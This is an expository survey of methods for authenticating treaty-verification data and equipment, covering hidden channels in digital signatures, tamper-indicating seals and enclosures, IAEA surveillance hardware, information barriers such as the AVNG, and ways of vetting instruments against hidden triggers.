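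Anderson and colleagues found that some choices of prime number in ElGamal's scheme also open a large hidden channel, even if nobody shares the private key. The prime in the first specification of the DSA would have given ElGamal signatures a channel of about 352 bits that anyone could read. Critics had suspected the DSA's designers of maximising the room for hidden messages, which a senior NSA official denied. Anderson and colleagues agree with the official, because the DSA calculates in a group of prime order, which closes this channel. A signer can still hide messages in DSA signatures by trial and error or by sharing the private key.

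The harm a hidden channel can do depends on what data the device can access. A signing chip that receives only rounded power readings can leak little sensitive information, but it could leak a lot if it shared a housing with a fast digitiser or a microphone. An information barrier helps if it reduces the measurement to a pass or fail before the signing chip receives it.

### Signatures with no free choice

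*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends replacing the DSA with a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. In its simplest form, RSA allows only one valid signature for each message, so if the signature verifies, the host knows that the device could not have hidden anything in it.

An important advantage of RSA is that the host can check from outside the device that a signature contains no hidden message. The host cannot do this with the newer methods that derive ECDSA's secret number from the private key and the message, because a dishonest device can ignore the rule and still produce valid signatures. Only someone with the private key could detect this. Some versions of RSA add random padding, which can also carry a hidden message, so the agreement has to specify a version without it.

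RSA signatures are typically 256 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. Most sensors can easily handle the extra size, but a large quantum computer would break RSA as well as ECDSA. ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant replacement, accepts many different signatures on the same message. If a treaty network adopted it to prevent future forgery, the host would lose its simplest defence against hidden messages.

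### Random numbers from both sides

If the scheme needs a random number, the host can help choose it. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives a method for the DSA. The device picks a secret number k′ and sends the host a value u that fixes k′ without revealing it. The host picks k″ and sends it back. The device must sign with the product of k′ and k″, and the host can use u and k″ to check that it did. Because the device chose k′ before it received k″, it could not control the product.

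Third parties can verify the finished signature as usual, but the host cannot prove to them that the signature contains no hidden message. The host and device must communicate for every signature, although they could prepare a stock of numbers in advance. Because the host sees u before choosing k″, it can also try different values of k″ until the monitor's signature carries a message of the host's own. Simmons called this the "Cuckoo's Channel". It should worry a treaty monitor less than it would a bank, since the host already controls the cables and has easier ways to send messages abroad.

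*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) uses a commitment to prevent the device from hiding a message in the number it chooses. The device first sends a sealed version of its number, which the host cannot read and the device cannot change. The host then replies with a random number, and the device multiplies the two. Neither side knows the other's number when it chooses its own.

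Desmedt regarded that signature method as less practical than another of his proposals, in which the host takes part in a live conversation between device and monitor:

1. The device sends the reading to the host, which passes it to the monitor.
2. The device turns a secret value into a number X and sends X to the host. The host makes a second number in the same way from a random value, multiplies it by X and forwards the product.
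3. The monitor replies with a random string of bits as a challenge.
4. The device calculates an answer that requires its private knowledge. The host checks the answer, multiplies it by its own random value and forwards the result.
5. The monitor uses the device's public key to check that the result fits the reading, the challenge and the product from step 2.

They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the monitor is confident. The host's random value scrambles anything the device tried to hide in its numbers, but the host still cannot answer a challenge by itself, so it cannot forge a reading. The monitor could also hide instructions to the device in its challenges, so in the full protocol the host and monitor choose the challenges together, again using a commitment.

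With this method, a treaty sensor that reports every second would need several rounds of messages for each block, and a broken link would stop authentication altogether. The proof also convinces only the monitor, and only at the time, so nothing remains to archive or for an arbiter to check. This removes the reason for preferring signatures to shared-key tags. The device can still send one bit by refusing to continue, though the host would notice. It could also put a little information in its public key or signal through the timing of its messages.

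### Rewriting what the device sends

To counter leaks outside the signature, the host can alter the message on its way out. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* distinguishes passive wardens, who only read messages, from active wardens, who change them. Wartime postal censors in the United States were active wardens. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

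The host can safely alter anything the signature does not cover. It can fill unused fields with its own random bits, set packet headers to standard values, and hold each message briefly so that all of them leave at exact intervals. (Some proposals for AI clusters involve rewriting network traffic in a similar way.) The monitor has to accept the delay and must not rely on arrival times to detect interference.

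Hidden messages are harder to remove from the readings themselves. Anderson shows that an active warden can block a hidden channel completely if the hidden information separates cleanly from the rest. Otherwise, the warden can only reduce how much gets through. A seismometer with three channels, sampled 100 times a second, produces 300 readings a second. If the lowest bit of each reading is noise, a rigged device can replace it with a hidden bit and send 300 bits a second, more than an ECDSA signature can carry. The host cannot scramble those bits after signing without breaking the signature. Both sides could agree to drop them before signing, but a monitor looking for faint signals may not want to give up the precision.

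### Review before release

At some sites, such as a nuclear weapon store, the host will want to review all data before it leaves and remove anything too sensitive. Older treaties met this need with instant film. Hughes (2021), in *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods*, recalls that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors to use cameras that made two prints at once, one for each side. With a digital file, the monitor has to worry that the host may have altered it while reviewing it alone.

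*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device developed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The box serves a set of sensors, which the parties can add or remove, and it combines secret and public keys. It first checks that the data came from authentic monitoring equipment, then signs them and sends them to the host. The host reviews the data, redacts them if necessary and forwards the rest to the monitor, which can still confirm that they are authentic. A natural division of the work is for the sensors to use fast shared-key tags inside the system and for the box to add the signature that outsiders can check.

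A Red Box signs the data before the host reviews it. If the signature depended on a random number that the box alone chose, a rigged box could hide part of a sensitive item in the signature. The host would then black out the item but still forward the hidden part with the signature. The box therefore needs either a signing method that allows only one valid signature for each message or a random number that the host helped to choose.

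An ordinary signature on a file fails if a single bit changes, so redaction requires extra structure. Hughes, who works at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, uses a tree of hashes. In the prototype, a small computer attached to a camera cuts each photograph into eight pieces and hashes each piece. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one "root" hash remains. The inspector takes the root away and the host keeps the photograph. If the host later blacks out one piece, it hands over the other seven and the original hash of the missing one. The inspector recalculates the root, and a match proves that the seven pieces are unchanged. Hughes demonstrated this on a photograph from a 2017 inspection exercise by redacting a sheet of paper in someone's hand.

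The root does not show whether the photograph was genuine in the first place. A host could prepare a false picture of an intact seal before the inspection and load it into the camera. Hughes suggests that inspectors include in the picture an object the host could not have predicted, or appear in it themselves, but concedes that a sophisticated host might insert the object as the camera takes the picture.

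*The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a later device that uses no keys or signatures and costs about $100. It reads a memory card, hashes every file, sorts the hashes and hashes the sorted list. It shows the result on a small screen, and both sides write it down before the host takes the card away for review. In tests, the inspector's software confirmed a complete set of files and a set with one file withheld. It also detected a photograph altered by adding a small red circle. The host can recalculate the number on the screen from the files, so a rigged box can't hide a message in it. But someone from the monitoring side has to be in the room to read the screen, so the device can't be used with unattended sensors.

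Hashes conceal photographs much better than they conceal short readings, because nobody can guess every pixel in even an eighth of a photograph. But if a host withholds one power reading from a 100-megawatt site and releases its hash, the monitor can hash all 100,000 possible values in one-kilowatt steps and find the match in less than a second. The usual solution is to append a long random number to each reading before hashing it, and to withhold that number whenever the reading is withheld. The host should supply these numbers, because a device that chose its own could hide messages in the numbers the host releases.

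The host can also redact a reading that would prove a violation. The monitor will see that an item is missing and, if the items are numbered, will know when the device recorded it, but it cannot tell whether the item contained a trade secret or evidence of a violation.

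## Enclosures and seals that show tampering

A signature is only as trustworthy as the housing around the key and the sensor. Even if no computer could guess the key, a few millimetres of aluminium may be all that keeps an intruder from reaching it. An intruder can forge readings that pass every check by copying the key from the signing unit without leaving a trace, or by feeding a false signal into the wires leading to the unit.

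*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) distinguishes seals from enclosures. A seal guards a recognised opening, such as a lid or a hasp, and does not reveal whether somebody has drilled through the side of the box. A tamper-indicating enclosure also reveals entry through the sides. Both must let the monitor tell afterwards that someone got in, but unlike a lock, neither has to keep anybody out.

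### Passive and active enclosures

A passive enclosure retains damage for an inspector to find. An active one contains electronics that detect an intrusion as it happens. Smartt and Gastelum's examples include these:

| Enclosure | Measurement | Alarm | Effect of a power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anodised aluminium | An inspector examines the oxide layer, whose texture differs from the metal beneath | Bare metal or a disturbed surface | None |
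| Printed shrink wrap in several layers | An inspector compares the overlapping ink patterns with a reference photograph | A pattern that does not match | None |
| Ordinary metal container | An eddy-current probe measures the wall's conductivity and magnetic permeability | A change since the last visit, for example from drilling or re-welding | None between visits |
| Optical fibres or conductive layers in the walls | Electronics check that light or current still gets through | A break | Monitoring stops unless a battery takes over |
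| Light, vapour or pressure sensor inside the box | Electronics monitor conditions inside | A departure from the normal state | Monitoring stops unless a battery takes over |

Passive enclosures are cheap and work for years without attention, but the monitoring party learns of tampering only when an inspector visits. Ordinary work in a nuclear plant also scratches them. In *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on 02-Sensitivity*, Smartt, Corbin and Livesay (2020) call visual inspection subjective and time-consuming. An active enclosure can raise the alarm at once, however far away the inspectors are. But an intruder might restore the darkness or pressure inside a box after opening it, so the electronics must record the change in a form that nobody can erase.

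Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, regards the difficulty of storing an alarm safely as the basic flaw of conventional seals. Between the break-in and the next inspection, an intruder can hide or erase the alarm, or replace the whole seal with a counterfeit. Johnston, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, recommends "anti-evidence" instead. From the day of installation, the seal holds information showing that nobody has tampered with it, and it erases that information at the first sign of tampering, so the intruder has no alarm to hide.

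An enclosure can also erase its signing key when someone breaks in, as the borehole authenticator did when anyone tried to raise it. The sensor can then no longer sign readings, and the host cannot restore the key. Readings from before the break-in remain valid.

The designer also has to decide whether the key should survive when the battery runs out. If the key is stored in memory that needs power, it is lost and an intruder gains nothing, but a long blackout disables the sensor until someone installs a new key. If the key survives without power, the sensor can restart by itself, but the active enclosure does not protect the key while the battery is flat. Losing the key is safer for a treaty sensor. This lets the host disable the sensor by cutting off its power, but the host could stop the data anyway by cutting the cable.

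### The IAEA's cameras and electronic seals

The IAEA uses both kinds of protection in its more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. The agency has almost finished replacing its older cameras with models based on the DCM-C5 and DCM-A1 units, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The DCM-C5 camera has an anodised aluminium housing that an inspector can check for cuts. Optical fibres in the walls detect a hole as soon as it breaks one of them. The housing contains what the IAEA calls a secure surveillance core component, which holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets. This component has its own active tamper detection, and tampering destroys the keys. Long-life batteries keep the camera working through extended power cuts. Because the sensor and the keys share one protected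 core, no exposed cable carries an unsigned picture. No housing can prevent the host from putting a photograph in front of the lens.

Electronic seals use similar methods on a smaller scale. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System closes a container with a loop of optical fibre, and conductive foil inside the seal's body detects attempts to open it. Its successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. ("Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography.) The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024. An inspectorate can also wire a seal to a camera that takes a picture when somebody opens the seal.

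The IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments above 99.9 per cent. It calculates this by dividing the number of system failures by the number of uses and subtracting the result from one. The figure is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of security, because a seal that someone had opened and reclosed undetected would count as available.

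### Short cables and small surfaces

Some sensors cannot share a housing with their signing unit. In a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, the IAEA may have to use an analogue camera and digitise the picture elsewhere. The cable from the camera carries unsigned data, so it needs a tamper-indicating conduit along its whole length.

Inspectors have a large surface to check on such a conduit. A conduit 50 metres long and 3 centimetres wide has a surface of about 4.7 square metres, some 36 times that of a camera housing measuring 20 by 15 by 10 centimetres. Part of it may also run behind walls or above ceilings. The IAEA has looked at a chip that detects tampering with the cable electrically, which would save the cost of special conduit. Where radiation and space allow, signing the data next to the sensor removes the need for a long conduit.

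Smartt and Gastelum point out that size matters for enclosures in general. Inspectors can check a small one more easily, and they may not be able to see the back or underside of a large one. Some methods work only on a small scale. For example, an inspector can compare the positions of mineral particles in the body of a seal with an earlier image, but can't do this across an entire cabinet door. Active systems work better for large areas. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so the agency doesn't have to seal each cask separately.

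### Seals with a random signature

An inspector who finds an undamaged seal must also confirm that it is the original, since the host could have cut the original off and fitted a copy. A seal therefore needs both a way of showing damage and an identifying feature that nobody can reproduce.

The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, consists of a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over the ends of a wire. Before installation, staff scratch a random pattern inside the cap and record it. To check the seal, inspectors have to remove it and send it to headquarters, where verification takes considerable time and effort (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024, *Puck Passive Loop Seal*). Inspectors can check its replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, on the spot with a handheld device.

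A random signature can be acoustic instead of visible. In the early 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories began developing seals for spent reactor fuel stored under water. A reading head sends an ultrasonic pulse into the seal and records the echoes, whose pattern is unique to that seal. Removing the seal destroys the pattern.

White and colleagues also recommend periodically replacing even good seals. The longer a seal stays in place, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack on it. If a design stays in service for decades, the adversary also has that long to exploit any weakness they find in it.

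### Keys from manufacturing flaws

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny manufacturing differences between parts into a number. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, describes one based on an ordinary memory chip. When the chip is switched on, slight variations in its transistors make each memory cell start as a 0 or a 1. The resulting pattern looks random and differs from chip to chip, but is nearly the same each time a given chip is switched on. The device can derive its private key from the pattern whenever it needs to sign data, then discard the key. An intruder who opens the device while it is off will find no stored key.

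A PUF can also prove identity without a key. Before installation, the monitor records the circuit's responses to a long list of challenges. On a later visit, it repeats a few of the challenges and compares the responses. Despite its name, a physically unclonable function could be imitated by someone with unlimited access who collected enough responses. *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* (Forden 2020) therefore proposes a PUF that breaks after a fixed number of queries. It is also unclear whether the responses stay stable over the decades that a nuclear weapon or a buried seismometer may remain in service.

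A PUF in a chip does not protect the box around it, so an intruder could leave the chip alone and connect a false signal to its input. To protect the box, the device has to measure the enclosure itself. Sandia's SecuritySeal does something similar with a film stuck over the join between a container and its lid. Lifting or sliding the film changes its electrical resistance and therefore the PUF's response, according to Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015).

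*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how such enclosures, when used for AI chips, could work without a backup battery. The device encrypts its secrets with a key that it calculates from measurements of the enclosure. If someone drills through the wall during a blackout, the measurements will differ when the power returns, and the resulting key won't decrypt the secrets. The device must also keep testing the enclosure while it is running, because an intruder could otherwise break in after it has calculated the right key.

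Setting the sensitivity is difficult because a few measurements change on their own with temperature and age, and the device has to correct these errors. Suppose it takes 1,000 measurements, of which 30 normally change over a year, and can correct up to 50 errors. A hole that changes another 15 would go unnoticed. If the limit were 35, the device would detect the hole, but an unusually hot summer might leave an untouched sensor unable to recover its key.

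### Materials that bruise

Sandia has also worked on making damage hard for inspectors to miss. Smartt and colleagues sealed the chemical L-DOPA inside silicone and epoxy. When air gets in through a hole, L-DOPA reacts with oxygen to form melanin, the brown pigment in human skin, and filling the hole does not reverse the reaction. In a drilling test, the stain spread over 22 hours, and one hole can eventually discolour the entire enclosure.

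White and colleagues used the same chemistry in a loop seal 3 centimetres across. They filled it with chopped, coloured beads, whose random arrangement also identifies the seal. Of 83 seals, one darkened for no apparent reason after assembly, and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. An installer would notice most such failures within two hours and could fit another seal. The seals survived drops from 3 metres and a force of 350 pounds. Drilled seals turned black within one to two hours, and pulling out the wire also set off the reaction.

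Aging was a bigger problem, because the seals darkened within two to four months at room temperature without any tampering. The team built 85 more in 17 versions, and all those with rubber-like plugs, which let the wire through, darkened in the same way. Only seals without plugs still looked fresh after four months. An inspector who came once a year might therefore find every seal dark and be unable to tell which ones somebody had opened. Radiation also darkened the seals. Those that touched a neutron source for 12 days turned so black that drilling into them made no visible difference.

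The method looks more promising for enclosures, since a solid box does not need a hole for a wire loop. *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) reports that Sandia's version for enclosures won an R&D 100 award in 2025. A sensor's housing still needs an entry for power and data cables, though, so the designers would have to find a better plug. White and colleagues tested for rough handling, harsh conditions and simple tampering, but a team that knows the design and has months to practise would be a much harder test.

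### Tests by practised attackers

Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent 15 years running that harder kind of test. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs. By 2006 the team had studied 244 in detail and defeated all of them. These ranged from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones and included some for nuclear use.

To count as defeating a seal, an attack had to get past the seal and leave it, or a counterfeit, in a state that reliably fooled the normal inspection. Tearing the seal off did not count. These are the results for the fastest attack on each design, by one well-practised person using only simple tools:

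| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds.

The evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is weaker than the evidence on times and costs. The team developed 393 attacks and proved 7 per cent of them, or about 28, in blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors. Another 7 per cent passed informal tests. For 52 per cent, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, no user was available, and the team relied on its own judgement. Alert inspectors might have caught some of those attacks.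 Even so, the blind tests show that real inspectors missed tampering, and a state has far more time and money than one person with $5 worth of tools.

The results also predate the Field Verifiable Passive Seal and the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, so they do not show how well either would resist attack. Only a similar test by people who want to break these seals would show that, and neither should be assumed to be more secure because it is newer or costs more.

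### The charge of "security theater"

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner say they think most programmes for seals and tamper detection, including nuclear ones, are "security theater", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer while doing little to stop an adversary. They count the enclosures around safeguards cameras as a form of seal. They find that designs are poor, procedures are inadequate, and inspectors almost never get the training and practice they need.

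They list 25 warning signs, such as pressure to get a device into the field, developers who call it nearly impossible to defeat, and a lack of scrutiny by anyone who thinks like a hacker. By their count, 16 of the signs often apply to seals and 17 to information barriers, while only six typically apply to the rule requiring two people to be present for sensitive work. These scores are weak evidence because the people who wrote the list also applied it, and they had already made up their minds about seals. They concede that others might score differently. The 244 defeated seals are much stronger evidence.

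Johnston and Warner see some value in security theater. It may deter an adversary for a while, and it can get inspectors into a facility, where they notice things and talk to the staff. The danger is that governments mistake it for real security.

The best reply to the critique is that a host must defeat the whole system without being caught, and testing a single seal on a laboratory bench does not reproduce this risk. Suppose a host has to get past an enclosure, a seal and a camera, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it. The total risk of exposure is then 66 per cent. Forden remarks that many policymakers think a state would be very unlikely to accept even a 50 per cent risk of being caught cheating on a treaty. That is an opinion about how governments behave, and a state that expected only mild consequences might well take the risk.

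Inspections add more to the host's risk of being caught if it has to tamper in many places. Suppose it must open 10 of 200 seals, and inspectors choose 40 at random to examine closely. They have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. If a close examination reveals tampering half the time, the host has about a two in three chance of being caught. But a host that needs to alter only one of 200 power meters has a 10 per cent chance of being caught at each such inspection.

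The calculation for layers also holds only if they fail independently. A host that can rehearse on copies of the equipment may reduce its risk of detection at one layer almost to zero, and other layers with the same weakness then add little. Johnston and Warner list reliance on multiple layers among their warning signs, along with adding new technology to an old system without fixing its main flaw. A seal, a fibre mesh and a camera together protect better than three seals of the same type, because practice on one helps little against the others.

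Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 per cent of the attacks, most of which changed how people install and inspect the seals. Countermeasures to another 27 per cent were feasible but harder or more expensive. Johnston also wants inspectors to know the likely attacks on the seals they use and to practise on tampered samples. Johnston and Warner call for sceptical outsiders to look for weaknesses in new equipment from the start of its design, while changes are still affordable, and for someone other than the developers to decide whether to use it.

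## Vetting equipment that both sides have handled

A seal helps the monitor only if the device was sound when it was sealed. From the 1990s, American and Russian specialists looked for ways to establish that instruments for measuring plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads were sound. Each side wanted to be the last to inspect the equipment in private, and much of what the equipment would measure was secret.

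### Green lights instead of readings

Gamma rays from a closed container show which isotopes of plutonium are inside, and neutrons show roughly how much there is. Inspectors already had reliable instruments for both measurements and knew how to authenticate them, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (2001). But using these instruments in the ordinary way on weapons plutonium would have revealed classified information, such as the isotopic composition of Russian plutonium (Kouzes and Fuller, *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, 2001).

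The Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on verifying classified nuclear material, turned to information barriers. The detectors and computers sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computers compare each measurement with an agreed threshold, such as 2 kilograms of plutonium, and show only a red or green light. If somebody opens the enclosure during a secret measurement, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases the data.

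An inspector cannot tell from a green light alone whether an instrument has measured anything, because someone could have wired the light to a battery. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) points out that an instrument the monitor cannot authenticate is a waste of money. The monitor would have to take the host's word about the instrument, and it would be cheaper to take the host's word about the canister directly.

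They wrote the guidelines with a store at Mayak, in Russia, in mind. The United States was paying for the store, which would hold up to 50 tonnes of plutonium from weapons. Russia was to build the measuring equipment itself to be sure it would reveal no secrets. One instrument would check every canister on arrival, and another would later measure a sample of canisters more thoroughly. American inspectors would watch Russian staff operate the equipment, but the only results they would see were the lights.

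### A plutonium detector built in Russia

Russia built one instrument of this kind, the AVNG ("attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays"). *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019) records that the United States, Russia and the IAEA all contributed to the initial design and that the United States paid for the final system. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the instrument and demonstrated it there in June 2009. American specialists had reviewed the design, the choice of parts and the test results at joint meetings over several years.

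The AVNG had an open mode for items that were not secret, in which an external screen showed the full measurements, and a secure mode, in which only the lights worked. A dishonest builder could make the device measure correctly in the open mode and show green for everything in the secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the designers guarded against this by using two computers. Sensors indicated to the control computer what type of container was inside and which mode was allowed. The measurement computer received no data from the control computer and carried out the same steps for every item. This safeguard works only if the wiring matches the drawings. If the control computer also operated the lights, the monitor would need to check that the control computer passed on the results unchanged.

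The demonstration lasted three days. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the lights were correct for every test item:

| Test item | Plutonium present | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | More than 2 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
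| Californium and europium | No | – | – |

A groove in each test container marked its contents as unclassified. On the last day, the operators filled the groove on the container with the 0.25 ratio, so that the AVNG would treat the contents as secret, and measured it again. This test would have exposed a device that showed three green lights for everything in the secure mode, but not one that gave false results only after some further signal. The operators also opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the AVNG shut down correctly each time.

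The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of it in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and at one point chose which plutonium source to measure next. All this is good evidence that the video showed that day's work, but it does not show what program was running inside the cabinet.

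The test sources came from the host as well. Mayak made the plutonium, and a second Russian institute measured it and sealed it in containers. American specialists checked the analysis of the measurements, and the seals were checked again at the demonstration.

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) treats the joint measurements on plutonium standards as only a first step towards authentication and leaves the rest as an open research question. The specialists met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but the project took far too long, partly because of budgets and policy, and many of the staff changed. MacArthur and colleagues consider the AVNG an exploration of joint development, not a true example of it. Thron and colleagues mention random selection of the AVNG's electronic modules for examination, but only as something the design would make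 easier.

### American monitors in Russian uranium plants

In the uranium plants, the monitor supplied the instruments instead of the host. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its dismantled weapons into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States. American monitors wanted to confirm the dilution. They were allowed to see enrichment figures, so their instruments needed no information barrier.

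The United States supplied portable detectors, which stayed at the Russian plants between visits. *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999) explains that the plants kept them under tags and seals and used them only when American monitors asked and were present. The monitors lacked certification to work in Russian facilities, so they could not operate the detectors themselves. Russian technicians took the measurements while the Americans watched, according to *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

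A larger instrument, the Blend Down Monitoring System, ran unattended on the pipes where the plants mixed highly enriched uranium with less enriched material. Los Alamos built the part that measured enrichment, and Oak Ridge built the part that measured flow. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) describes how the flow monitor uses neutrons to split some of the uranium atoms in the gas, then times when the fragments reach detectors downstream.

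Russia had to approve the system before the Americans could install it. *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities* (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000) describes the process. A Russian testing centre wrote the requirements and assessed the equipment against them, a second institute reviewed the assessment, and the nuclear regulator gave its approval in late 1998. The Americans had already run the system at a plant in Kentucky and shown it to a Russian delegation, so they did not need further acceptance tests. After the installation in January 1999, a committee with members from both countries inspected the equipment before anyone loaded the radioactive sources. The process took most of two years, even though nearly all of it concerned safety and plant operations.

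In February 1999, with the approved equipment already on the pipes, the two governments still disagreed about how the United States would remove and use the data. They also had not agreed on a procedure for handling discrepancies between the instrument's readings and the plant's own records. A Russian official called the installation a pilot test, while American officials insisted that Russia had already agreed to equipment at the other plants.

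Benton, Decman and Leich (2005) report in *Transparency* that installations in 2003 and 2004 extended the monitoring to all the blending. Inspectors periodically downloaded and analysed the data, according to *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*. The system still could not show whether the uranium had come from weapons, and its flow measurements had a specified accuracy of plus or minus 20 per cent, according to GAO.

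Money had helped to open the plants to monitoring. Russia expected about $12 billion from the sale and accepted stronger monitoring in 1996 in return for an advance payment of $100 million. A host with nothing to sell might be less willing to accept foreign equipment.

### Triggers that tests miss

In both programmes, inspectors could test an instrument on known material. Such tests find bad designs, poor workmanship and broken parts. But Geelhood and colleagues point out that if a hidden switch waits for an outside signal, a test will reveal it only if somebody makes the host send that signal.

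Suppose the trigger is a sequence of 40 pulses, each either short or long. There are about 1.1 trillion such sequences, and an inspector who tried one every second would need about 35,000 years to finish. Fuzz testing, which feeds a device large numbers of random inputs, might set off a simple trigger but would almost certainly miss this one.

A host could send trigger pulses by radio, through the power cable or as sound. The enclosure therefore has to block incoming signals as well as prevent secrets from leaking out. Shielding cannot block every trigger, because the detector has to receive radiation from the inspected object. A host could place a small source with an unusual gamma-ray energy next to a fake warhead and program the device to show green whenever it detects that energy. The information barrier would then hide the evidence from the inspector. A circumstance, such as the date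 or the type of container, could also serve as a trigger.

If tests cannot rule out a hidden switch, the monitor has to understand the whole device. Geelhood and colleagues therefore ask for complete openness about hardware and software, and for designs that an inspector can follow:

- The host hands over the source code with comments, the build instructions and a copy of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The monitor builds the program again and compares the result with what is installed. Without this comparison, the source code might describe a different program.
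- The device has no unnecessary functions, and its builders disable any hardware it does not use. It has little or no operating system, because a full one is generally too complex to authenticate.
- The circuit boards have printed connections that inspectors can trace by eye. Kouzes and Fuller also want inspectors to photograph the boards and compare them with a duplicate at home.
- The software never modifies itself.

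These requirements rule out much ordinary equipment. Buying a commercial program without its source code may save a little money at first, but the monitor then has to reconstruct how the program works, which costs much more.

Buying parts anonymously gives some protection against alterations aimed at one customer. Tolk recommends these "blind buys" for compilers as well as hardware, and suggests buying enough processors and memory chips for the entire inspection regime, from a single production lot where practical. The monitor can then compare later samples with known originals.

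### Deliberately old processors

Kouzes and Fuller suggest that an older processor may be better than a newer one with many unneeded features. Glaser (2018) takes the idea much further in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, with a radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The detector stores sensitive information only on punched cards. The chip's designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they had no reason to hide a switch in it for that purpose.

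This is a good argument for trusting the design, but it does not show that a particular chip follows the design. A host could put a new circuit inside an old package. Inspectors can check for this because a 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which they can compare with a reference under a microscope. A modern processor has billions, so advanced AI chips are much harder to verify. Old processors are slow, but comparing a few measurements with thresholds takes little computing.

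### One copy to use, others to take apart

Even with an open design, someone has to check that the actual instrument follows it, which again raises the dispute over which side gets to inspect the instrument last in private. MacArthur and colleagues summarize each side's traditional position as "we build it; we get it last" in slides for their 2012 paper.

Their procedure gives the host the last private look and compensates the monitor with a random choice:

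1. Host and monitor design the instrument together and collaborate as far as possible on building and testing it. Each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host inspects several copies in private and certifies them.
3. The monitor chooses one certified copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any remaining copies go into storage under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home in any way it likes, including taking them to pieces.
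5. Both sides test the chosen instrument at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has certified every copy, so it has no reason to care which one the monitor chooses. The monitor can never examine the instrument in use privately, but it can study supposedly identical copies for as long as it wants. If the host alters a copy during step 2, the monitor might take that copy home to study.

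Random selection has to come after the host's last private access to the equipment, and the selected copy must then stay unchanged. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. It removes the limits on time and access, but two sets of equipment are difficult to guard, especially when one includes a large detector deep inside the host's territory. If the host can swap that detector after the selection, nothing the monitor learns at home applies to the instrument in use.

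The swap need not be technically sophisticated. *Defining the questions*, a research agenda on the human side of authentication, lists sleight-of-hand substitution and visual diversion among the neglected problems. An inspector who has checked a hundred circuit boards may not notice a colleague from the host state swapping one.

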